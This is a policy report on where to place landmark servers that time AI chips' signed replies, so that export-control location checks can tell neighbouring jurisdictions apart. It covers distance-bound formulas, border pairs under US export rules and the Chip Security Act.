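# Placing landmark servers to tell neighbouring jurisdictions apart in AI chip location checks

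## What a landmark server measures, and why borders are hard

A landmark server, or landmark, is a trusted computer at a known location that measures how quickly an AI chip answers a message. No signal travels faster than light, so the answer time sets an upper limit on the distance between the chip and the landmark. A government that restricts exports of AI chips can use that limit to check that a chip is still in a country where it is allowed to be. The check is simple when the nearest forbidden territory is across an ocean, but difficult when it is just across a river. This difficulty largely determines how many landmarks a government needs and where to put them.

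The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but a buyer abroad can resell a chip or ship it onward. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls, cannot reliably tell where chips end up, as Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, acknowledged for the first time that smugglers had taken the company's advanced chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

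### One timing check, step by step

A chip could in principle report its own position from GPS, but GPS signals often fail to reach the inside of a data centre, and researchers have built a device for about $200 that fakes them. For these reasons, Brass and Aarne favoured timing in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Nvidia is now developing a timing system.

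*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how a landmark server times a chip's response. The chip opens an encrypted connection to the landmark over the Internet. The landmark sends a challenge, in effect a number the chip could not have predicted, and starts timing. The chip signs the challenge with a private cryptographic key that no other chip holds and sends the result back. When the reply arrives, the landmark stops the clock and checks the signature. The time from sending the challenge to receiving the reply is the round-trip time (RTT), in milliseconds (ms). The landmark does all the timing, so nobody has to trust the chip's clock.

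The chip signs its reply to show that the reply comes from the right machine. Without that check, as Tee and Happel (2026) point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, an owner could move the real chip abroad and leave a decoy to answer. They also doubt that a key stored on the chip is safe from someone with laboratory equipment, and propose identifying each chip by tiny manufacturing differences that show up when it runs a special program. Their tests on 24 Nvidia H200 chips identified the right chip in up to 100% of cases, but each run took about 2.9 seconds. The landmark would have to subtract the expected computing time from the RTT, and if the computing time varied by just 1%, the 29 ms of uncertainty would correspond to 2,900 km of optical fibre. Tee and Happel acknowledge that an owner could hide a move within this variation. A signature takes the chip far less computation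 and so adds much less uncertainty to the timing, but it identifies the chip only if the key stays secret.

A message may wait in a queue at any switch along the way, so the landmark repeats the exchange and keeps the lowest RTT, which includes the least waiting. Hatsnet's *Taipei, Taiwan → Tokyo, Japan RTT* (2026) lists 50 probes on 20 October 2026 with RTTs between 30.91 and 34.84 ms, while light in fibre would have needed at least 20.58 ms. Using the highest reading instead of the lowest would have added 393 km to the estimate of how far away Tokyo could be.

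This kind of check works only while the chip is switched on and connected to a network. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) note in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that it would miss a diversion during shipping until somebody installed and connected the chip.

### Two signal speeds

The landmark turns the lowest RTT into a distance bound, the greatest distance at which the chip could be:

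distance bound = ½ × lowest RTT × signal speed

The formula halves the round-trip time (RTT) because the signal travels out and back. On a map, the bound is a disc centred on the landmark, and the chip is somewhere inside it. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) applied the formula to a rented Nvidia B200. Their nearest measuring device recorded an RTT of 0.79 ms, which put the chip within 79 km of the device.

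The calculation uses the speed of light in fibre, about 200 km per millisecond, or two-thirds of its speed in empty space. At this speed, each millisecond of round-trip time (RTT) adds 100 km to the disc's radius. This assumes that the reply travelled through ordinary glass fibre all the way, as most long-distance Internet traffic does. Somebody could use a faster radio or satellite laser link to make the chip appear closer than it is. IAPS considers this plausible for a determined adversary but laborious, partly because the signal loses time whenever it passes from one medium to another.

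Using vacuum speed, about 300 km per millisecond, requires no assumption about the route, and no technology can exceed it. However, each millisecond of round-trip time now adds 150 km to the disc's radius, so the radius grows by half and the area more than doubles. Honest chips will therefore fail more often. After some trials with real ping times, IAPS made a rough guess that more than half of checks at vacuum speed might end in a false negative, meaning that a chip fairly close to the landmark still replies too slowly to pass. The true rate would depend heavily on how near the landmarks were.

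Researchers on Internet positioning have also tried converting delay into distance at a rate slower than fibre speed, fitted to local conditions, because cables rarely run straight. This shrinks the discs but makes them estimates, and a chip with an unusually direct connection can fall outside them. A private fibre line, which companies can lease in much of the world, is enough to cause this. It cannot break a bound calculated at fibre speed, because its light moves through the same glass. If the test has to hold against a dishonest owner, the realistic choice is between fibre speed and vacuum speed.

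### Why a slow reply proves nothing

The owner of a chip can delay its replies by holding them back or routing them indirectly, but nobody can make them arrive sooner than the signal speed allows. Alpay and Alpay call round-trip time "one-sided evidence" because a short time proves that the chip is near the landmark, but a long one doesn't prove that it is far away.

Ordinary networks produce long RTTs even when nobody is cheating. IAPS traced a message from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 km, although the cities are about 7,500 km apart. It also found that the average RTT between Seoul and Shanghai was about 356 ms, slightly more than the 349 ms between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. At fibre speed, 356 ms gives a distance bound of 35,600 km. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so any RTT above 200 ms produces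 a disc that covers the whole planet.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest that if a slow reply means the measurements cannot rule out a restricted location, the regulator should treat the chip as if it might be there. A smuggler then gains nothing by adding delay, because slower replies only ensure that the chip fails the check. But the failure is still not evidence of smuggling. AI Frontiers suggests that an unusually wide range of possible locations could itself be a warning sign, which seems too strong on its own, given how Seoul and Shanghai are connected. Avellar and Grunewald have a more modest use in mind, in which an anomaly leads to a video inspection or a visit. Even this works only if chips that have not moved usually pass. If half of them fail because the landmarks are too far away, inspectors will spend most of their time checking them.

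### The country test and the site test

To find a chip that could be anywhere, an operator needs discs from several landmarks, preferably on different sides of the chip, and looks for where they overlap. Export enforcement often needs less, because the regulator usually has a claimed location already and wants to know that the chip is not somewhere the rule prohibits.

This narrower check is a country test, and a single disc can settle it. The chip is somewhere inside the disc. If the disc contains no prohibited ground, the chip is not on prohibited ground. Its exact position makes no difference, and nor do slow replies to other landmarks. (Sometimes two discs that both include prohibited ground overlap only in permitted territory. An extra landmark can then rescue a site that no single disc would clear.)

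The country test is also harder to fool than full positioning. An owner can shift an estimated position by adding different delays for different landmarks. IAPS cites 2010 work by Gill and colleagues in which such attacks moved the apparent location by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. Adding delay does not help in a country test, because it can only enlarge a disc, making it more likely to include prohibited ground. To cheat, the owner would need a faster path, a decoy with a stolen key or a corrupted landmark, all of which are harder to arrange than a delayed reply.

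A site test is stricter because it checks that the chip is at or near its registered address. It could reveal that an owner has moved the chip within a permitted country, perhaps on its way to somewhere else. This requires a small disc and a nearby landmark. The 79 km disc around the B200 would confirm the region but could not distinguish between two data centres in the same town. A site test therefore needs many more landmarks, and it gives the operator more detailed information about where companies keep their equipment. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, appears to need only a country test. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee text, which is about chips "illegally diverted to destinations of concern".

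### Tokyo, Shanghai and a landmark in Osaka

IAPS worked through two hypothetical cases using real network times. In both, a Japanese company buys a controlled chip and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. In the first, the company installs the chip in central Tokyo. In the second, it resells the chip to a restricted Chinese company, which installs it in Shanghai.

The times are averages from WonderNetwork, a public measurement service. Its pages, such as *Global Ping Statistics Yangon and Osaka*, list the average, lowest and highest of 30 pings between two cities. A ping measures the round trip, so the IAPS example's one-way times of 4.665 ms from Tokyo and 24.24 ms from Shanghai correspond to RTTs of 9.33 and 48.48 ms. This report adds the vacuum-speed bounds and straight-line distances below to the original example.

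| Chip's true location | RTT to Osaka | Distance bound at fibre speed | Distance bound at vacuum speed | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 9.33 ms | 933 km | about 1,400 km | about 400 km |
| Shanghai | 48.48 ms | 4,848 km | about 7,270 km | about 1,370 km |

For a chip in Tokyo, the fibre-speed disc extends 933 km from Osaka and stops short of China, so the chip passes. For a chip in Shanghai, the disc extends 4,848 km and covers most of East Asia, including Japan. This result rules out neither country, and IAPS concludes that the regulator should investigate.

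The margin in the Tokyo result is smaller than it looks. China's nearest corner, where it meets Russia and North Korea, is roughly 960 km from Osaka, less than 30 km beyond the edge of the disc. Another 0.3 ms of RTT would have extended the disc into China. If we assume the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum, the disc reaches Shanghai, and the chip fails the check even though it is in Tokyo.

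Part of North Korea lies inside the disc even at fibre speed. IAPS argues in a footnote that North Korea is so poorly connected to the global Internet that a chip there could hardly reach Osaka in under 5 ms, and that its traffic would look odd in other ways. This is probably right, but it is a judgement about networks, whereas the exclusion of China rests on the speed of light in fibre. The disc also includes a small part of the Russian coast near Nakhodka, about 910 km from Osaka, where the isolation argument does not apply. The simplest remedy is a landmark in Tokyo. An RTT of 2 ms between a chip and a server in the same city would give a disc with a radius of 200 km, containing only Japan and the surrounding sea.

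### When the border is close

Japan is a fairly easy case because water separates it from every country that matters here. IAPS lists some pairs of cities that would be harder to tell apart: Qingdao and Seoul (about 600 km), Singapore and Kuala Lumpur (about 300 km), and Gdańsk and the Russian city of Kaliningrad (about 100 km). At fibre speed, a landmark in Gdańsk would need a reply in under 1 ms to exclude Kaliningrad. Even that would not exclude Russia, since the Russian border is closer to Gdańsk than Kaliningrad is. O'Gara and colleagues say that locating chip users near such borders may require unusually high accuracy, and suggest satellite links as a possible supplement to the Internet.

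When prohibited territory is only tens of kilometres away, an honest chip has very little time to reply. If a landmark is 30 km from the border, the chip must complete the exchange in less than 0.3 ms at fibre speed, or 0.2 ms at vacuum speed. That time has to cover travel in both directions, every switch on the route and the signing of the chip's reply. A cable detour of 10 km each way adds 0.1 ms.

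## Deciding which borders have to be told apart

A planner should check whether the law treats the two sides of a border differently before designing a timing check precise to a fraction of a millisecond. Only a narrow river separates Hong Kong from Shenzhen, so telling them apart by timing would be very hard, but it is unnecessary because US export rules prohibit the chips in both. The servers do have to distinguish the two sides of the Taiwan Strait, which is much wider.

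US rules also continue to apply after the first sale. Avellar and Grunewald explain that foreign firms and individuals who resell a controlled chip are liable under them too. A Malaysian distributor who sells one to a buyer in Shanghai without a licence breaks the same rules as a California exporter who does so. Many of the borders that matter therefore lie between two foreign countries.

### Where US rules prohibit the chips

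BIS sorts countries into groups and sets licence requirements for each group. In early 2026, sellers needed a licence to send advanced data-centre chips to countries in three of these groups, with exceptions for some close partners. BIS defines the three groups by national security, missile technology and arms embargoes, and mainland China is in all of them. Prohibited ground for a chip is any territory where it needs a licence and does not have one.

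Hong Kong was a separate destination with more lenient rules until 23 December 2020, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Removal of Hong Kong as a Separate Destination* (2020) put it under China's licence requirements. The rule also placed Hong Kong in the arms-embargo group, because the State Department had decided that the embargo on China covered it. Some paperwork still differs because Hong Kong runs its own customs and export-control systems. For example, applicants shipping there do not need the Chinese end-user statement that BIS requires for some exports to the mainland. But the rule was still in force in early 2026, and the Chip Security Act would not reverse it. Hong Kong and Shenzhen are therefore on the same side of the border that US rules draw, and a disc that includes either of them fails the country test.

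Macau kept its separate entry, but in January 2023 BIS applied to Macau the same chip controls it had imposed on China three months earlier. For AI chips, Macau therefore belongs in the same group as Hong Kong.

BIS treats Taiwan as a destination separate from China, although Beijing claims the island. The 2020 rule removed Hong Kong from a list of "cooperating governments" eligible for certain exemptions but left Taiwan and Singapore on it. In early 2026, sending a chip to Taiwan did not by itself require a licence.

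Russia, Iran and North Korea are the simplest cases. All three are under a US arms embargo, and other US restrictions block nearly all sales of advanced technology to them.

Some chips can legally be sold to China, however. In January 2026 BIS began to judge applications to sell chips of roughly the class of Nvidia's H200 to China and Macau case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. A licensed H200 in Shanghai may therefore sit legally beside an unlicensed chip that is there illegally, and no distance bound can separate the two. Because each chip signs its replies, the operator can look up its licence and then decide which territory the disc must exclude. The AI Overwatch Act, another bill before Congress, would make the rule more uniform for the newest chips. The version in the Senate's defence bill would ban sales of chips such as Nvidia's Blackwells to "countries of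 concern" for 18 months, according to *Tech* (2026), a July news item reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks.

Some violations don't depend on where the chip is. BIS also requires a licence when the buyer has its headquarters in China, even if the chip goes somewhere else. A Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia could break that rule while every chip stayed at its registered address. Avellar and Grunewald treat this as a separate problem, end-user verification, which involves checking who owns and controls the customer.

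### Singapore and Malaysia

In early 2026 Singapore and Malaysia were both permitted destinations, and exporters did not need a licence to ship AI chips to either on grounds of location alone. The US nearly tightened these rules twice in 2025. In January the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped the number of advanced chips going to each country, but the Trump administration dropped it in May, just before companies had to comply. In July the Commerce Department drafted a rule to restrict shipments to Malaysia and Thailand, out of concern that buyers there were passing chips to China, but did not issue it that year. BIS can change its country tables at short notice, so a planner should check the entries for Singapore and Malaysia again before paying for any servers.

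The concern about Malaysia had some basis. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, IAPS researcher Erich Grunewald described the usual pattern, in which a shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China. While the chips are still in Malaysia, only a site test can give warning.

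Since 14 July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit under the Strategic Trade Act 2010 to export high-performance AI chips of US origin or move them through the country to another destination. Companies don't need the permit to move chips between data centres within Malaysia. The trade ministry also reminded companies that the Act requires at least 30 days' notice before they ship an unlisted item if they know or reasonably suspect that the buyer will misuse it.

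The two governments would therefore need different things from a landmark. A chip that crosses from Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, into Singapore has moved between two countries that the US allows, but if it had no permit, the crossing breaks Malaysian law. If Malaysia used timing checks to enforce its rule, a chip without a permit would be prohibited everywhere outside Malaysia, including Singapore. Malaysia would then need a far more demanding test of which country a chip is in than the US needs there.

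If the US required a licence for Malaysia alone, the border with Singapore would matter to the US government as well, but mostly for chips sold to companies in Singapore. A location check would have to show that those chips were not in Malaysia. A chip licensed for Malaysia would not usually break US rules by being in Singapore, unless its licence tied it to a particular site.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

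The Chip Security Act would make some form of diversion check a condition of export. Its wording has changed several times. The most detailed guide to what a landmark network would have to prove is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the version that Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican and the bill's House sponsor, offered to the House on 28 June.

Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips sent to a foreign country or transferred within one. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern". The bill defines this as a country under a US arms embargo, or any other country the Secretary names, so it is enough to check which country the chip is in. The U.S. House of Representatives' earlier *Draft ANS for Chip Security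 Act* (2025) more loosely required mechanisms that "implement location verification", which could have meant verifying anything from the country to the street address.

The embargo list differs from the BIS licensing map. It includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but also countries such as Belarus and Myanmar, so a landmark plan that considered only China would miss Poland's border with Belarus and Thailand's border with Myanmar. In early 2026, exporting advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates required a licence, but the country was not under an arms embargo. A chip smuggled there from Japan would be in the country illegally but could still pass the bill's test, unless the Secretary had added the Emirates to the list. Macau may also need to be added, because the BIS chip rules name it separately from the embargoed countries.

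Landmark servers are only one of the permitted methods. The bill lists "ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server" alongside periodic on-site audits and attestations by a reliable company that keeps the chips under its control. The Secretary could also approve other mechanisms and set different requirements for different regions and companies. If a data centre is so close to prohibited territory that even a chip in its declared location cannot pass a timing check, Commerce could accept an audit there and use landmarks elsewhere, so the network does not have to cover every site. The bill could not be read as directing the Secretary to require a kill switch, geofencing, or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware.

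The reporting rule would have more effect on where servers go. Commerce's final rule could require a report to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has *not* gone to a destination of concern, after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. Under this wording, a chip that had not been diverted but whose disc reached across a border would be reportable until a better reading or an audit cleared it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a supporter, described a narrower duty in its 2025 *The Chip Security Act*, in which companies would keep the location data and notify the authorities only on credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Under the broader wording, every false alarm caused by a distant landmark could be reported to BIS.

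The reporting requirement has also become less certain. In the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which Rehman quotes, the final rule "includes" a reporting requirement, but in the June version it "may include" one. The June version also doesn't specify who would report, and directs the Secretary to seek public comment on which categories of people the duty should cover. An August 2025 version (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) had placed a notification duty on holders of export licences.

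The bill does leave room for site tests, since it lets the Secretary verify a chip's location and keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. Rehman argues that this record should be compulsory, partly because it could help to verify a future treaty. BIS would struggle to run site tests widely now, because it lacks a reliable list of where chips are supposed to be. Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS's licence and export filings show cumulative shipments, not what is in a building today. Data centres in its Validated End User programme, which approves trusted facilities in advance, are an exception because they must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

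The main requirement applies when somebody exports, re-exports or transfers a chip, so a processor installed in Johor before the rule took effect would apparently not be covered until it changed hands or left the country. The Secretary's separate power to verify locations does cover chips already abroad.

### Where the bill stands

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) dates from 8 May 2025. The House version cleared its committee on 26 March 2026, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The vote was 42 to 0, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a press release from the Office of Representative Bill Huizenga. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia as a member, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia's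 own staff had told him they could do the tracking, though they never put that in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

The bill's best chance now is the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. In mid-July senior senators reportedly put it in a package of changes to the Senate's version, with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. Democrats had just voted against opening debate on that version. MeriTalk reported that the House passed its own version by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July while the Senate remained stalled. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures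 for Defense Bill* (2026). Negotiators were expected to release the final text that month.

If the June wording became law at the end of December 2026, Commerce would have to tell Congress which mechanisms it favoured by late July 2027, propose regulations by late September and finish them by the end of the year. Anyone planning a network before July would have to guess how many chips it would serve. The borders it would have to tell apart are easier to predict, because most of them depend on embargoes already in place.

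### Which pairs need which test

The table is for an advanced chip with no licence for China, under the BIS country rules of early 2026. A site test is needed where permission depends on an address, as it can when BIS approves a particular data centre.

| Border pair | Status under US rules | Test needed | Change that would alter the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong and Shenzhen | Both prohibited | None between them; a country test elsewhere must exclude both | The US restores Hong Kong's separate status, or BIS licenses a chip for one side only |
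| Macau and Zhuhai | Both prohibited | None between them; a country test elsewhere must exclude both | BIS lifts the chip controls on Macau |
| Taiwan and mainland China | Taiwan permitted, China prohibited | Country test | BIS licenses that chip for China |
| South Korea and North Korea | South permitted, North prohibited | Country test | The US ends its embargo on the North |
| Poland and Russia (Kaliningrad) | Poland permitted, Russia prohibited | Country test | The US lifts its controls on Russia |
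| United Arab Emirates and Iran | Emirates need a licence, Iran prohibited | Country test, plus a site test if the licence names a data centre | BIS drops the licence requirement for the Emirates, which removes the site test |
| Singapore and Malaysia | Both permitted | None for the US; a country test if Malaysia enforces its permit rule by timing | BIS requires licences for one of them, or caps chips country by country |
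| Malaysia and Thailand | Both permitted | None for the US; a country test if Malaysia enforces its permit rule by timing | BIS revives the 2025 draft and licenses chips for one country only |

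## Working out how close a landmark must be

A planner who knows which territory is prohibited can use a map to measure how far each possible landmark is from the nearest part of it. A landmark 120 km from prohibited territory can clear a chip only if the chip's distance bound is below 120 km. IAPS gives a similar coverage rule, in which the shortest distance from a location to restricted territory must exceed the bound. The planner has to measure from the landmark, not the chip, because the landmark is the centre of the disc in which the chip could be.

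An honest chip may reply too slowly to pass the check. To predict whether it will pass, the planner needs to know how far the chip is from the landmark, how directly the cable runs between them and how long the equipment takes to answer. The formulas and worked examples in this section are this report's own, except where the text names a source.

### The placement rule

The rule uses four quantities:

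- *d* is the straight-line distance from the chip to the landmark, in kilometres.
- *g*, the border gap, is the distance from the chip to the nearest prohibited ground, in kilometres.
- *s*, the route stretch, is the length of the cable route divided by the straight-line distance.
- *t*, the response overhead, is the part of the round-trip time (RTT) that goes on equipment and not on travel, in milliseconds.

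The signal travels *sd* kilometres of cable in each direction, or 2*sd* in total. Light in fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so

RTT = 2*sd*/200 + *t*

The landmark then converts the RTT into a distance bound, at 100 km per millisecond for fibre speed or 150 km for vacuum speed:

bound at fibre speed = *sd* + 100*t*

bound at vacuum speed = 1.5*sd* + 150*t*

If the cable were perfectly straight and the equipment added no delay, the fibre-speed bound would equal the true distance. Detours and equipment delays make the bound longer.

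Now suppose the landmark is directly behind the chip, on the side away from the border. If the border is roughly straight, the landmark is *d* + *g* kilometres from prohibited ground. The site is certifiable, meaning that an honest chip there can pass, if the bound is smaller than that:

at fibre speed, *sd* + 100*t* < *d* + *g*, so *d* < (*g* − 100*t*)/(*s* − 1)

at vacuum speed, 1.5*sd* + 150*t* < *d* + *g*, so *d* < (*g* − 150*t*)/(1.5*s* − 1)

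Where the border bends around the landmark, the planner should replace *d* + *g* with the landmark's distance from the nearest prohibited ground in any direction.

The table applies the rule to three cases with a route stretch of 1.5.

| Border gap | Response overhead | Landmark must be within (fibre speed) | Landmark must be within (vacuum speed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 0.05 ms | 10 km | 2 km |
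| 100 km | 0.2 ms | 160 km | 56 km |
| 100 km | 1 ms | No distance works | No distance works |

In the first case, 12 km of cable would connect the chip to a landmark 8 km behind it. The RTT would be 0.17 ms, which gives a bound of 17 km at fibre speed. Prohibited ground begins 18 km from the landmark, so the chip passes with 1 km to spare. At vacuum speed, the same RTT gives a bound of 25.5 km, so the chip fails.

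The last two cases have the same border gap and differ only in how fast the equipment responds. At fibre speed, 1 ms of overhead adds 100 km to the bound, which is enough to cover the whole gap, so even a landmark in the same room as the chip could not rule out the neighbouring jurisdiction. Each 0.1 ms cut from the equipment's response time reduces the border gap needed by 10 km at fibre speed, or 15 km at vacuum speed.

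### How straight the cable has to be

The stretch of 1.5 is an assumption, and the answer is sensitive to it. Bozkurt, Aqeel and colleagues (2018), in *Dissecting Latency in the Internet's Fiber Infrastructure*, cite a rule of thumb for Internet delay: multiply the straight-line distance by 2.1, then divide by the speed of light in fibre. They estimate that better-chosen routes over existing US long-distance cables could reduce the multiplier to a median of 1.3. In the middle case above, a stretch of 2.1 would shrink the permitted distance at fibre speed from 160 km to 73 km, while 1.3 would extend it to 267 km. (The 2.1 figure describes total delay, so it probably includes some equipment time that the rule counts again in *t*.)

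A cable map alone is not enough to find the stretch. Bozkurt and colleagues found that delays were sometimes much higher than the cable route's length would predict. The stretch can be largest over short distances. If a chip and a landmark are 10 km apart, but their networks exchange traffic only in a city 100 km away, each message travels about 200 km in each direction. The stretch is then about 20, and the fibre-speed bound is at least 200 km. This is why IAPS recommends giving landmarks direct access to data-centre fibre, with as few routing components as possible in between.

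Mistakes about stretch or overhead do not make the test less secure, because the landmark uses neither number. It measures the RTT, converts it to a distance at a fixed speed and compares that with a distance on the map. If the planner guesses too low, chips in permitted locations fail and the government has to move a server or improve a connection, but the mistake does not let a chip on prohibited ground pass.

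### Why the landmark belongs behind the chip

Putting the landmark inland gives the disc more room to grow before it reaches the border. The table shows how much this matters for a border gap of 100 km, a stretch of 1.5 and an overhead of 0.2 ms.

| Landmark's position | Its distance from prohibited ground | Greatest distance from chip (fibre speed) | Greatest distance from chip (vacuum speed) |
|---|---|---|---|
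| Directly behind the chip | *g* + *d* | 160 km | 56 km |
| Beside the chip, equally far from the border | *g* | 53 km | 31 km |
| Between the chip and the border | *g* − *d* | 32 km | about 22 km |

An earlier placement rule does not account for this difference. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, an online post that builds on a proposal from the Center for a New American Security, sets the longest permitted RTT to the time light in a vacuum would take to travel from the chip to the border and back. It then calculates how close the server must be to the chip on a slower network. In its example, the border is 900 km away, so the limit is 6 ms. The network takes 0.03 ms per kilometre, so the server must be within 100 km of the chip. This rule suits a landmark beside the chip. It is stricter than necessary for one further inland and unsafe for one nearer the border, where a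 disc of the permitted size could include prohibited territory.

Avellar and Grunewald recommend dense networks of landmarks near countries where the risk of diversion is high. When applying this, it would be better to start from the data centres closest to the border and look for server sites just inland of each one. Servers placed only to be near the border might end up in the last town before it, with most of the country's data centres farther inland.

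A landmark across the border, in the prohibited country, adds little. Every disc around it includes some of that country, so even an instant reply could not clear the chip. A slow reply would not prove that the chip was far away, because the owner can delay replies at will. A fast enough reply would prove that the chip was in the prohibited country, which might catch a careless smuggler, but anyone who knew about the landmark could avoid this by adding delay.

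Some location-checking systems do surround the device. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (Abdou and van Oorschot, 2019) describes one in which three servers around a claimed location measure their delays to the device and to each other, then check whether the device is inside the triangle they form. In tests on 80 research machines in North America, the system wrongly accepted 1% of machines outside the triangle and wrongly rejected 2% of those inside. Those results leave out machines inside the triangle but close to its sides. A data centre near a border would be close to a side if all three servers stood in permitted territory. The method also compares network delays with each other rather than with a physical speed limit, so an unusually fast connection could make a device outside the triangle appear to be inside.

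The same system estimates the delay between a server and the device in whichever direction is faster, by sending messages from one server through the device to another. Abdou and van Oorschot report that this is likely to be more accurate than halving the RTT, and *Internet Location Verification* (2018), a thesis, suggests that ordinary landmarks could use it too. It is less suitable for a country test, because an owner could add delay to make the chip appear closer to one of the servers, whereas with a plain RTT added delay can only make it appear further away. The calculation adds the delays on two of the paths and subtracts the delay on a third, so slowing only the third lowers the estimate.

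### What several discs add

The American Security Fund, an advocacy group, and GeoComply, a location-technology company, wrote in a 2026 paper supporting the Chip Security Act that each added server shrinks the area where a chip could be. An extra disc never enlarges that area, but it may not shrink it in the direction that separates neighbouring jurisdictions.

Suppose two landmarks are 100 km apart on a line parallel to the border, with the chip midway between them. Each is 50 km from the chip. If both bounds are 10% too long, each disc has a radius of 55 km. The discs overlap in a narrow lens only 10 km wide along the line between the landmarks. But the tips of the lens point towards the border and away from it, and by Pythagoras they reach

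√(55² − 50²) ≈ 23 km

on each side of the chip. If the border is 30 km away, the pair clears the chip although neither disc could do so alone. If it is 20 km away, the lens crosses the border and the test fails.

More landmarks along the same line would not help. Another server 100 km from the chip, with the same 10% error, would produce a disc that contains the whole lens. Cutting the error to 1% would still leave the tips of the lens 7 km from the line. An error of 10% is also optimistic. With a stretch of 1.5, the tips would be 56 km from the line even without any equipment delay.

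A single landmark 50 km directly inland of the chip, with the same 10% error, would do better than the pair, because its disc would extend only 5 km past the chip towards the border. If no suitable building exists there, two landmarks could be used, each 50 km away and diagonally behind the chip, one on each side. The overlap of their discs would extend about 7 km past the chip.

Several discs are most useful where prohibited territory lies in more than one direction from the chip. If it lies to the north and east, a landmark south of the chip can exclude the northern part and one west of the chip can exclude the eastern part. The overlap of the two discs then excludes both parts, though either disc alone might not.

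### How long the equipment takes to reply

Near a border, the response overhead can determine whether a site can be certified at all. The overhead includes the time a message spends in network cards and operating systems, and the time the chip takes to sign its reply. It may also include time spent relaying messages. According to an anonymous implementation outline that builds on the work of IAPS, most AI chips cannot run the exchange themselves, so an ordinary processor in the same server has to pass messages to and from them.

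Network software takes very little time on an idle machine. *Energy-Proportional Data Center Network Architecture Through OS, Switch and Laser Co-design* (2021) measured an average of 3.2 microseconds between a program's request to send a packet and the network card starting to transmit it, on a machine with almost everything else switched off. That adds about 0.3 km to a fibre-speed bound. According to *Cloudy Forecast* (2023), the standard Linux network software can add 20 to 110,000 microseconds compared with programs that bypass it, equivalent to 2 to 11,000 km. Taking the lowest of many readings removes most of this variation if the machine is sometimes quiet.

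The delay that the landmark itself adds is easier to remove. *Waiting at the front door* (2026) notes that many modern network cards can record in hardware when a packet arrives. If the landmark's card also records when the challenge leaves, using the same clock, the measured RTT excludes delays in the landmark's software.

Signing can be much slower. *Secure Remote Attestation with Strong Key Insulation Guarantees* (2022) reports that producing and signing a report on a machine's state took 3.4 ms with its own signing method and 31.7 ms with an older Intel system. At fibre speed, these times would add 340 km and 3,170 km to the bound. A complete check takes even longer. *EnclaveX* (2026) measured an average of 1.16 seconds to check the state of a protected virtual machine and its Nvidia H200, with both ends of the exchange on one computer so there was no network delay. This would add about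 116,000 km, nearly three times the Earth's circumference.

The landmark should therefore complete any long check before it starts the clock, and time only a short signed reply. The AI chip must produce that reply itself. If the long check gave the ordinary processor a key to answer alone, the owner could move the chip and leave the processor behind. Similarly, in the outline based on IAPS's work, the processor should only relay signed messages, never generate them.

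None of these figures gives the time an AI chip needs for one short signature. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* guesses that it is under 1 ms, but the rule requires a much more precise number, since 0.2 ms and 1 ms produce opposite answers in the table above. A planner also can't calculate it from a graphics chip's bulk signing rate. *Secure Remote Attestation with Strong Key Insulation Guarantees* cites 8.7 million signatures per second, but graphics chips reach such rates by working on many signatures at once, so a single signature may take far longer than that rate implies. The simplest way to find out is to put a test landmark in the same rack as the chip, because with only a few metres of cable between them, almost the entire RTT is overhead.

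The landmark can safely subtract this overhead from every reading only if it subtracts the shortest time in which any chip of that model could reply. Subtracting the average would make a chip that answered faster than average appear closer than it was. The post suggests a different correction, in which the server times both an ordinary ping to the chip's address and a signed reply, then looks at the difference. However, according to the post, an owner could slow the ordinary pings in advance to hide a longer journey to the chip.

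### Choosing the signal speed

In the middle case above, the landmark must be within 56 km of the chip at vacuum speed, compared with 160 km at fibre speed. However, using vacuum speed means the government need not rule out faster links such as radio or hollow-core fibre, which guides light through air.

The risk of assuming fibre speed is limited, because even a signal moving at vacuum speed can cover only one and a half times the fibre-speed bound. With a landmark 120 km from the border, a chip on the prohibited side would have to be within 60 km of the border to pass the check, and closer still once equipment delays are counted. A reasonable policy would be to assume vacuum speed wherever a server can be close enough, and fibre speed with occasional inspections elsewhere.

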